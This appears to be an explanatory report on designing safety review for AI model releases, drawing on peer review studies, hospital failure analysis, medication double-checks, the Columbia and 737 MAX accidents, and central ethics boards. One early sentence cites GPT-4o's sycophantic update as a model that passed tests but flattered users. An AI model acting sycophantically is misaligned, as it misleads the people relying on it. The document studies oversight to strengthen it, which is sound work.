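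Evidence on validity is scarcer, because funders and journals rarely know which decisions were right. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared papers' review scores with their citation counts. They found no significant correlation among 414 accepted papers, but rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere tended to receive more citations if they had scored higher. They concluded that the review had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* found that reviewers at the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International* agreed substantially about which papers to accept, but found no association between their recommendations and later citations.

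Citations are a rough measure of quality, since a careful paper on an unfashionable subject may get few. The result for rejected papers is mildly encouraging for safety review, which mainly needs to recognise bad cases. However, a poor paper's weaknesses are usually visible in its text, while a dangerous model may have excellent test results, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o did.

### Two hospital teams looking for the same dangers

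The closest comparison to a safety review comes from two English hospitals in the same National Health Service trust. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had a team at each hospital analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. In FMEA, a team draws the steps of a process, lists what could go wrong at each step, scores each possible failure and recommends changes. Both teams included a senior doctor, a senior nurse and a senior pharmacist, and followed the same instructions.

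The two teams described the process in much the same way. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Between them, they named 43 different causes and agreed on 10, and they made 56 different recommendations and agreed on nine.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. By the same arithmetic, two independent lists of 50 with 17 failures in common suggest a total of about 50 × 50 / 17, or 147. The teams found 83 between them, which would leave 64 that neither listed. The real number could well be higher, because both teams probably found the obvious failures more easily.

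Both teams missed an important kind of failure. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the teams' lists against 22 incidents that staff at the hospitals had reported over three years. Thirteen were of kinds the teams had foreseen. Of the other nine, seven involved doses that staff had failed to give, which neither list included. Comparing the lists would not have revealed this omission, because both teams had made it.

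The teams also scored failures very differently. They rated each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three numbers. One team's highest score was 168, which it gave to three failures. The other team gave 34 failures a score of 168 or more. If the trust had acted on every failure that scored at least 168, the choice of team would have determined whether it had three failures to address or 34.

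Even when reviewers agree on the scores, multiplying them could lead a lab to give a frequent nuisance the same priority as a rare disaster. A failure with a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 8 gets the same result as one with a severity of 8 and a likelihood of 3, if they are equally hard to detect.

The study involved only two teams and 14 volunteers, so it cannot show how much teams usually differ. Shebl thought the teams' membership might explain part of the gap. The team with a laboratory manager treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists added two pharmacy reviews. If so, a lab's choice of reviewers also affects which dangers they are likely to think of.

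### How far this evidence applies to AI releases

Dangerous releases are probably much rarer than bad papers, which makes agreement between reviewers harder to interpret. In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, 20 of them dangerous, two independent reviewers reach the same verdict on about 82% of the releases. But they would agree on about 80% by chance, because both approve most releases.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and complete agreement at 1. These two fairly good reviewers have a kappa of only about 0.10, lower than the average of 0.17 that Bornmann and colleagues found among journal reviewers. If half the releases were dangerous, the same two people would have a kappa of 0.49. So a low kappa doesn't prove that a lab's reviewers are poor, nor does high uncorrected agreement prove that they are good, because two people who approve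 everything always agree.

Reviewers judge papers partly on novelty and importance, which are matters of taste. Whether Heron can help a novice make a biological weapon is a factual question that testers can collect evidence on, so release reviewers may agree more than these figures suggest. But unlike a paper, a model may behave differently in use than it did in tests, and release reviewers also have to predict what millions of users will do with it.

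Mistakes in release review can also be harder to undo than mistakes in conference review. Researchers can submit a wrongly rejected paper elsewhere, and more than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues, but a lab cannot recall model weights once it has published them. The higher stakes may make release reviewers more careful, but they often work for the company that wants to launch the product, which puts them under pressure that anonymous conference reviewers do not face.

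The percentages from peer review are therefore poor estimates for a lab. The finding that qualified people can notice different faults in the same material is more likely to apply, since it held for both the NeurIPS committees and the hospital teams. A lab could measure the problem in its own reviews by sending a random tenth of releases to two panels that do not know about each other.

### Running the panel

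Members should write down their judgements before they meet. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes four mock NIH panels with 42 experienced reviewers. After discussion, average agreement within panels rose from 0.09 to 0.67, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to slightly below zero. Each panel had settled on its own view, and since panels that contradict one another cannot all be right, the stronger agreement within them was not a sign of better judgement.

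In one meeting, three reviewers each announced a final score of 4 on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The chair remarked that 4 was a very favorable score given the serious concerns they had raised. One reviewer changed to 5, and the other two immediately did the same.

Scoring the applications before they met did not prevent these reviewers from converging. A lab should also keep the original verdicts and ask anyone who changes their mind to record the fact or argument that persuaded them. The decision owner can then tell whether the panel learned something or just followed its chair. The evidence for this step is indirect, because the study compared only four panels and did not test it.

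Discussion is still useful. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that members of hospital failure analysis teams gave considerably different scores, and that different ways of combining those scores produced different priorities. They suggested that agreeing on scores through discussion may be best, because members then hear one another's reasons. Before a lab's panel scores anything, it should pool the dangers that each member has listed separately. Pooling would have given the hospital teams 83 possible failures to consider instead of 50.

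Fixed questions make it more likely that someone considers each known danger, but reviewers can still disagree. NeurIPS reviewers all had to answer the same question about ethics review and still flagged different papers. *Structured peer review* describes a pilot of fixed questions at 23 journals. Reviewers at least partly agreed about the flow and structure of 72% of manuscripts, but about the quality of the statistics in only 52%. These figures do not show whether the questions increased agreement. The form should also ask reviewers about dangers it leaves out, because otherwise they may all miss the same ones.

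Labs can help reviewers apply the same scale by having them separately score several old releases, without being told the outcomes, and then compare their reasons. This should help most when some reviewers are harsher than others, as one of the hospital teams seems to have been. At NeurIPS in 2014, however, harshness accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that correcting for it would have raised the agreement between single reviewers only from about 0.46 to 0.50. Most of the remaining disagreement was about particular papers. Practicing on past cases may also make reviewers too attentive to the most recent failure, and these studies did not test whether it improves later decisions.

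Another option is to have the same few experts judge every case in their field. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial of this system for grant proposals, in which an average of 4.3 expert readers reached a reliability of 0.88. That figure was for ratings of the researchers, and the readers may have agreed partly because they relied on easy cues such as publication counts. A small standing panel would also bring any blind spots it had to every release it reviewed.

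Expertise alone does not seem to make reviewers agree. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers with more and less expertise agreed about equally often on which applications deserved funding. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that most effects of factors such as expertise, experience and similarity on agreement were small.

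A panel of experts can disagree more and still find more problems, so low agreement is a weak argument against using them. A cybersecurity specialist and a biologist should notice different problems, and Bornmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that such a mix can lower agreement while improving validity. Averaging their scores would waste this advantage, because if the biologist finds a serious danger and two colleagues outside the field rate the release as safe, the average hides the only informed opinion. The panel should instead have to resolve each specific danger that a member raises.

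AI models can also act as reviewers, as Claude did for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A model can read far more material than a person and check every release against the same questions. But running one model five times is not the same as having five reviewers, because the copies have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Models from different developers may share fewer blind spots, though they learn from much of the same text. A lab could include models when it tests how often its reviewers miss the same problems.

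Finally, the panel can assign one member to argue against release. This measure has the least evidence behind it, since neither the NeurIPS experiments nor the hospital study tested it. But one NeurIPS committee found faults that the other missed, which suggests that a determined search by one more person can turn up something important. The risk, as the mock NIH panels show, is that a confident challenge can move everyone's scores whether or not it is right.

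When two committees reviewed a paper for NeurIPS in 2021, one acceptance was enough unless someone found a "fatal flaw". Because of such flaws, the organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted. In two other cases the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal, so they jointly set conditions for acceptance. A lab could likewise require its critic to name a specific way the release could cause harm and the evidence that would settle the matter, and hold the release until someone has checked that evidence.

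## Making someone answerable for the decision

Even with able reviewers and a sensible approval rule, a lab's review can fail because nobody feels responsible for the result. One cause is what psychologists call social loafing, the drop in effort that Sagan warned about among security guards. Another is that a decision can pass through so many people that nobody can say afterwards whose it was. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands".

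Suppose Heron does serious harm after release. The testers can say they reported their scores accurately, the panel members that they relied on the testers' report, and the chief executive that the panel raised no objection. They may all be telling the truth and may all have worked hard. A lab can therefore prevent loafing and still have the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to a decision that no one can be held responsible for it.

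### Two people checking the same thing

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured how much people slacken when they share a task. Participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system's decisions. Some worked alone and others worked in pairs. Cymek told some pairs that only the team's result would count, and led other pairs to expect feedback on their individual performance.

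People who expected feedback only on their team's result made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. These pairs did no better than one person, even when Cymek combined what both partners had found. People who expected individual feedback checked about as carefully as those working alone, and their pairs found more failures than one person did.

A 25% drop would take a release reviewer who catches 80% of dangers down to 60%. If two reviewers at 60% made independent mistakes and both had to approve a release, together they would catch 84%. The lab would pay for a second review and gain only four percentage points over the original 80%.

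Later experiments were more encouraging. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search 320 images for rare targets, as in breast cancer screening. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. People working alone found about 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent inspectors. Nobody reduced their effort, although the pairs believed that only their joint result would count. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

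In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. Second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with almost 9 for first inspectors. Pairs still found far more targets than people working alone, partly because first inspectors seem to have tried a little harder when they knew a partner would see their work.

Individual feedback is therefore not always necessary. Workload may explain some of the difference, because the 2018 participants were handling multiple tasks at once, while the 2024 participants had only one. A release reviewer with three other launches to review that week is more like the 2018 participants.

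Cymek also describes an experiment by other researchers that is closer to release review. People looked for errors in a document that somebody else had already checked. Those who followed a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, while those who followed a less reliable one did not. A review panel may likewise be least careful with reports from the testing team it trusts most.

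The same could happen with an AI reviewer. *Lean back or lean in?*, a paper on human-robot teams, argues that members are likely to loaf when nobody can trace the outcome to any one of them. If a model and a person both read Heron's risk report, the lab should record separately what each found.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used second checks for decades, and many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital.

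The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse "primed" the second by sharing information that could influence the check. A nurse who is asked "this is five millilitres, isn't it?" is likely to agree.

Double-checking made no clear difference to the odds of an error where the rules required it. The odds were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

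For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and they did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, and the errors that did occur were potentially less serious. Nurses who ask for a check may be acting on a real doubt, so the second nurse knows what to look for. They may also be more careful and would have made fewer errors anyway. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

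This study also cannot show whether independent checks work, because it observed so few of them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies of the practice, three of them randomised trials, and their quality varied considerably. A later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, warns that a record of a completed check does not establish that the second nurse actually checked. The obstacles it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

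If a lab's second reviewer starts from the first reviewer's conclusion, that conclusion influences their judgment. The lab can make the second review more independent by giving the reviewer the test results without the verdict, and time away from other work. Cymek concludes that second checks are most useful where individuals miss a lot, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, and where the checkers have no competing tasks. Reviews of dangerous models often meet the first two conditions, but managers have to make sure that reviewers have no competing tasks.

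### Columbia: safety staff who depended on the programme

Professional reviewers also have employers and budgets to think about. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) asked why NASA's managers had judged the strike harmless despite their engineers' concerns.

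The engineers analysing the strike wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. Two managers approached the Defense Department without going through the official channel, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no, but she never directly asked the engineers who wanted them.

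A contractor's manager told one of the engineers' leaders that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators asked the engineers what that meant, most of them shrugged. They needed pictures to judge the damage, but had to show it was bad before they could get any.

Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. NASA's highest-ranking safety official heard about the possible request for pictures and said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

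Ham's part in the decision is easy to identify, so this was not purely a case of many hands. But the engineers and safety officials deferred to the same managers, who relied on one another's answers. Pictures might not have saved the crew, but they would at least have shown NASA whether the crew was in danger.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the safety officials' passivity partly to money. Shuttle managers "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the programme they were supposed to check. One official held four roles across the programme, the local centre and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so in meetings they could either approve the engineers' work without much scrutiny or argue against people who almost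 always knew more.

The commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident had warned NASA about this and asked for a safety office with direct authority, independent of the programmes. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for their funding.

In 2003 the investigators went further and recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical standards, have the sole power to grant exemptions, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

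Their evidence that such bodies work came from the US Navy's reactor and submarine programmes and from the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the Air Force. Rockets that it checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector, though the two groups may also have differed in their designs, budgets and missions. The Aerospace Corporation also had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. If an AI lab made its safety panel independent but left it to read other people's reports, the panel would lack the corporation's capacity to do its own technical work.

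Reviewers whom a lab places within its teams are in much the same position as NASA's safety staff if the product group pays them and decides their promotions.

### Boeing: employees who acted for the regulator

At Boeing, the checkers depended for their jobs on the company they were checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets approved companies do some certification work on its behalf. According to ArcaMax, the Boeing employees who do this, called unit members, certify inspections, repairs and other tasks, which helps the FAA maintain oversight with limited staff. They also know the aircraft well, which is the usual argument for distributed review.

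The FAA had delegated much of the work of approving the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees before two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later blamed a new software system that Boeing had developed for the aircraft (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

In 2019, the FAA took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of continuing problems with production quality. Airways notes that an airworthiness certificate covers one newly built aircraft, while the FAA approves the design separately. The 2019 change therefore gave the FAA a final check on each new 737 MAX, but an aircraft built correctly to a flawed design could still pass.

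Members of Boeing's unit also continued to report pressure from the company. The transport department's inspector general, an expert panel ordered by Congress, and the Senate Commerce Committee's own whistleblower report all described undue pressure, according to a letter from the committee. The inspector general urged the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to regain its powers, and the FAA agreed to do so by the end of September 2025.

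That September, Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks, according to the FAA's *Boeing Airworthiness Certificates*. The FAA compared the results over eight months and found them similar, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the power to certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

Few AI labs have tested delegation this directly, but the comparison has weaknesses. The two groups certified different aircraft, so similar overall results do not show that they would have found the same faults in the same aircraft. Both groups could also have missed the same kinds of faults. Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own staff. Cymek's first experiments suggest that people check more carefully when they expect someone to assess their individual work, so the result may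 not last now that the trial is over. The FAA could guard against this by rechecking a random selection of aircraft Boeing has already certified.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, wants the agency's inspectors inside Boeing's factories instead of simply "signing off at the end", Airways reported. The FAA expects this plan to help inspectors find risks earlier in manufacturing. However, inspectors who spend years in one factory may grow too close to the people there.

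In November 2025, the NBAA (2025), a business aviation association, reported that the FAA now also allowed approved companies to do some of the certification of pilots and other aviation staff. The inspector general is examining how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

### How a central panel can weaken responsibility

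The Columbia and 737 MAX accidents both support moving approval away from the people who want to launch. But once a central panel exists, developers may start to see safety as the panel's job and stop looking for problems that its questions don't cover. A manager who would have hesitated to release Heron alone may submit it to the panel to see whether anyone objects.

Cymek's experiments give some reason to doubt that this always happens, because first inspectors did not ease off when they knew a second inspection would follow. However, each session lasted about an hour, and no participant had a launch date to meet. A lab can reduce the danger by requiring the team to state in writing that it considers the release safe, and why, before the panel reviews the release. The panel should refuse to consider a release if the team will not make this statement.

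Another problem with a panel that only advises is that an executive can overrule it without recording why. The panel can later say it gave a warning, and the executive can say safety staff took part. Columbia shows the confusion an unexplained refusal can cause. NASA told the military it no longer needed help because it had found its own resources. But according to notes obtained by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Ham said NASA had dropped the idea because it could not have repaired any damage it saw, and because the programme did not want to spend the resources.

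The engineers received neither explanation. They did not know that the refusal was partly a response to someone else's request, so they wondered why NASA had turned them down and whether their analysis was still worth doing. If they had seen Ham's reasons, they could have challenged them. The investigators found no sign that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to find out how good the military's pictures would be.

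### A decision owner who gives written reasons

When many people contribute to a decision, the most direct way to make someone answerable for it is to name one person as its owner. Others can still advise or withhold consent, but the owner has to know what they said and explain the result.

Naming an owner does little if that person doesn't hear bad news. Ham had the authority to get pictures of Columbia's wing, but she asked other managers about them instead of the engineers. A lab should require the decision owner to hear directly from the people who ran the tests, including anyone who disagrees with the summary. The owner for Heron could record which tests they had read about, whom they had spoken to and what remained unknown. Anyone could check that record the next day, even though it might take years to learn whether the release was dangerous.

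The owner's decisions also depend on what they have to answer for. Someone who will lose their job for missing a danger, but hear nothing about false alarms, has good reason to block almost everything. At a company with a product to sell, the pressure is usually to approve the release, because everyone notices a late launch and a near miss may never come to light. Blaming the owner is also a poor substitute for fixing the review. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that individuals must answer for their actions, but that NASA could not solve its problems simply through resignations and transfers.

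When the owner overrules advice, the written explanation should address the specific objection. Suppose the panel wants two more weeks to test Heron's use of a web browser, but the chief executive decides to release Heron now. "The benefits outweigh the risks" would not be an adequate reason. The chief executive could write that Heron will be able to read web pages but not fill in forms, that this removes the danger the panel described, and that the lab will withdraw the browser if anyone finds a way around the restriction, all of which the panel can check.

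The written explanation for overruling the panel should go to the panel and the board of directors before the release, while they can still act on it. This rule would have helped with Columbia, because the engineers would have discovered that Ham misunderstood who wanted the pictures. It would have helped less with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which went ahead without the joint board's approval, because people don't write down reasons for overruling a panel they haven't consulted.

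Written reasons have drawbacks. Lawyers may advise executives to write as little as possible, because the document could become evidence in court after an accident. Executives may also learn to produce standard paragraphs that satisfy the rule. Auditors can look for both problems, and a panel can reject an answer that would fit any release. Some panels may avoid objecting if every objection creates work for the chief executive, so panels should also put their advice in writing, whether or not the chief executive follows it.

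### Stop authority for teams

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board found that this was not true in practice. NASA had put up posters telling staff to speak up if something was unsafe, and Rocha mentioned them in the email he never sent.

A lab should therefore judge stop authority by its use. It can track how often people stop work, how quickly someone investigates, and what happens to the careers of those who were wrong to stop it. If nobody has stopped anything for a year, the work may have been safe or the staff may be afraid to stop it. An anonymous survey or a planned exercise could help tell which.

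The engineers in 2003 needed the power to obtain evidence. Stop authority would not have solved their main problem, because Columbia was already in orbit. Model reviewers can be in the same position if they must prove that a behaviour is dangerous before they get time to test it. A lab could let any reviewer with a specific worry order one test of limited length and cost without justifying it first. The decision owner could refuse, but would have to explain why in writing.

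Who bears the burden of proof may matter as much as who can stop the work. NASA's managers asked engineers to prove that they needed pictures of the wing, when the managers could have taken on the burden of proving that the wing was sound. OpenAI's rule for pausing activity after an alert puts the burden on the people who want to continue. Such a rule leads to more false alarms, so it suits work that could cause harm a lab could not undo.

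A 2002 task force on the shuttle proposed giving an independent safety group a stronger power, one of "three keys" to every launch, with NASA and its contractor holding the others. The investigators thought this solution imperfect, but they agreed that an independent group should be able to halt preparations or intervene after launch. For an AI lab, a third key is equivalent to requiring another approval, with the same increase in false alarms. It would also add little beyond a signature unless its holder can examine the evidence independently.

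### The three lines model

Many large companies, especially in finance, divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. Schuett explains that it gives each group a different job, to prevent both duplicated work and gaps. At an AI lab, it might look like this:

| Line | Who might belong to it | What they would do about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| **First: owners** | The executive in charge of Heron and the teams that build it | Manage the danger and answer for the release |
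| **Second: risk function** | A chief risk officer and specialist safety staff | Help the teams, monitor them and challenge their conclusions |
| **Third: internal audit** | Auditors who report to the board of directors | Tell the board how far it can trust the other two |

The model addresses the problem of many hands by keeping the people who create a risk responsible for it. If the second line misses a danger, the executive in charge of Heron is still responsible. The model also helps outside directors, who work part-time and depend for information on executives who may tell them what they want to hear. The chief risk officer might tell the board that Heron's cyber risk is low, while the head of audit reports that the method behind that estimate is flawed.

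Because one NASA official held four roles, the person who advised the programme also had to assess that advice. The combined duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer raise a milder version of the same concern.

Schuett acknowledges that the model has critics, and its popularity is not evidence that it prevents disasters. The second line's job is awkward because specialists who helped a team design Heron's safeguards must then challenge that team's claims about them. Having three lines could also encourage each group to do less and rely on the other two. Boards can suffer from "assurance fatigue" when several groups send them uncoordinated reports. A smaller lab might do better with one capable reviewer whom the product side cannot dismiss than with three thinly staffed departments.

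### Protecting people who disagree

Rocha's unsent email is an example of a common failure. People who see a problem may not report it because they feel torn between their values and their loyalty to colleagues, or because they fear retaliation. Schuett suggests taking such concerns to internal audit, which is independent of senior management. An engineer whose research lead has threatened them over a launch could then go to someone other than the lead's boss.

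A confidential channel protects the objector but does not ensure that anyone deals with the objection. The lab also needs to give each serious objection to a named person, who must answer it by a set date before the release. The answer can be that the objector is mistaken. If the objector still disagrees, the lab should pass the disagreement to the decision owner in the objector's own words.

Without such a procedure, people tend to express dissent in other ways. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported his view that Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. A resignation can alert the public, but it also removes someone who is worried from the next review.

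The fears about unreleased models that Mills reported for Axios on 24 November suggest a much wider disagreement. More than two dozen people described the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where some insiders thought the problems were fixable and others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

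A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI had already slowed the release of Astra in August because the model might be Critical. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Six days later, news broke that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

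These actions are evidence against the claim that the companies always put profit first. The report is also weak evidence of how common the doubts are, because people who talk to journalists are probably not typical of the staff. But two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as one disgruntled team, and they have seen models that outsiders have not.

The replies described company policy but did not say who had considered the employees' objections or what answer they had received. If the employees raised their doubts internally and were overruled, they should be able to read the decision owner's reasons. If they never raised them internally, the companies need to find out why they preferred to tell a reporter.

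## What happened when research ethics review moved to central boards

American hospitals and universities once relied almost entirely on their own boards to review research on people. Over the past 25 years, much of this work has moved to central boards that review a study on behalf of all its sites. An AI lab that replaces team sign-offs with a central panel is making a similar change, and the hospitals' experience gives some idea of what it might gain and lose.

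### From a board at each institution to one board for a study

The boards grew out of the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which the US Public Health Service began following the course of the disease in African American men in 1932. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men, and the study continued until a press report exposed it in 1972. Congress responded in 1974 with a law requiring organisations that sought federal money for research on people to set up a review board, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the agency that investigates federal programmes for Congress.

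Having a board at each institution suited studies that one researcher ran at one hospital much better than it suited trials at hundreds of hospitals. Daniel Nelson, who directed the research ethics office at the University of North Carolina, called such a trial "essentially a take-it-or-leave-it proposition" for each site, according to Relias Media's *Central vs. local IRB for multisite research*. A board that disliked the design could keep its own hospital out but had little hope of changing the study. It therefore spent its effort on what it could control, such as the wording of the consent form.

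The National Cancer Institute created a central board for its large trials in 2001. At first, a hospital's own board could accept the central board's review or do a full review itself, and it stayed responsible for local matters. The institute later made the central board responsible for the whole review at hospitals that joined.

Elsewhere, the government at first only encouraged central review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, issued guidance in 2006 favouring it for multi-site trials. Four years later, Jerry Menikoff argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that using many boards was an ethical problem as well as slow, because it spread responsibility so thinly that participants might face undue risks. This is the problem of many hands again, this time among hospitals rather than managers. *Resources to assist in the transition to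 a single IRB model* recounts that local boards still differed in how willing they were to defer to another board.

Central review then became a requirement. NIH announced in 2016 that it expected the multi-site studies it funds to use a single IRB, and DIA Global Forum's *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency* dates the start of that policy to 2018. In 2020, the Common Rule extended the requirement to nearly all federally funded research on people that involves more than one institution.

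Privately funded drug and device trials are the main gap in the single-IRB requirement. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed extending it to these trials, but the agency seems not to have finished the rule. In June 2026, HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's plan to speed up trials, described the requirement as something FDA was considering. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that it would need formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still counted it as a proposal in July. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *The Foundation's Role in Advancing Medical Product Development in the United States* (2026), an August summary from a non-profit that supports FDA, lists a "Single IRB Rule" under final actions and guidance, but a heading in a summary is weak evidence that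 FDA completed the rule within weeks. Hospitals in many private trials can therefore probably still insist on their own review.

### One study, many verdicts

The strongest complaint against local boards was that they treated the same study differently. *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, 2003) describes how a genetic study of cystic fibrosis went to the boards of 42 treatment centres. At the 31 centres that sent back their records, the boards had rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it an expedited review and 24 sent it to the full board, so two of these boards picked at random would have chosen different procedures about 36% of the time.

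The boards also disagreed about what to tell participants and whom to ask. They required between one and four consent forms, and 10 of the 31 did not require researchers to get the children's own agreement. Differences in state law or in the patients' ages might explain some of this, but they are unlikely to explain why one board judged the risk to be high and another judged it to be minimal.

Approval times varied just as widely. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes a single protocol that went to 68 hospitals, where approval took between 1 and 303 days. Most boards used the expedited procedure, which took a median of 30 days, compared with 25 for a full review. A lab that creates a fast track for routine releases should check that it takes less time than full review.

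Some groups of local boards were much more consistent. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* covers 14 sites in a study of how to improve care. Their boards chose similar levels of review and took about 14 days on average, with no significant difference between universities and hospitals. The researchers attributed this consistency to the nature of the study and the prepared materials they had sent to every site. If they were right, a lab could reduce the variation between its teams by giving them a better standard file, without creating a panel. But one study of a fairly uncontroversial subject is weak evidence that the same would work for a dangerous one.

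In 2011, Abbott and Grady systematically reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards. They found wide variation in how boards worked and what they decided, and very little evidence on how well boards protected participants.

Boards that are consistent can still focus on the wrong things. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* discusses work by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Yet when a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce it, and half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Editing a consent form is easier than making a trial safer, which may require redesigning it. Reviewers of AI model releases could similarly edit a model's published description instead of asking whether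 its safeguards are strong enough.

### Local knowledge and random variation

Supporters of local boards reply that sites differ. Klitzman (2011), in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, interviewed the leaders of 34 boards and 12 other members and administrators. They said they knew the patients and the researchers, could settle questions in an informal chat, and felt a particular duty to protect their "own" subjects. They were wary of central boards, whose quality they thought depended on their members. But the interviewees were defending their own jobs, and their criticism also applies to local boards, which vary too.

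A difference between boards reflects local knowledge if a fact about the site explains it. In that case, a second board at the same hospital would have asked for the same change for the same reason. A change that depended on who attended the meeting was random variation, and removing it does not harm participants.

Klitzman, Pivovarova and colleagues (2019), in *Local Knowledge and Single IRBs for Multisite Studies*, looked for knowledge of this kind by interviewing 103 people at 20 boards that reviewed studies for several sites. The interviews produced four types, and each has a rough counterpart in an AI lab:

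| What varies between sites | Example from the interviews | Possible counterpart in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| **Culture and language** | Many people in one recruitment area spoke only Navajo | A product's users speak a language that the safety tests left out |
| **Geography and income** | A $100 payment is a stronger inducement in Mississippi than in the San Francisco Bay Area | Many of a product's users are teenagers or in distress |
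| **Researchers** | An investigator is already running 20 studies | A team has three launches in the same month |
| **Institutions** | A hospital pharmacy may not stock a drug the study needs | A product lacks monitoring that the panel assumes it has |

Many of the people interviewed thought boards exaggerated these differences. One chair said institutions raised them to protect their turf, and added that "everybody has the same Starbucks". A board in another state can easily look up the legal age of adulthood, for example, and can learn what language a hospital's patients speak if it thinks to ask.

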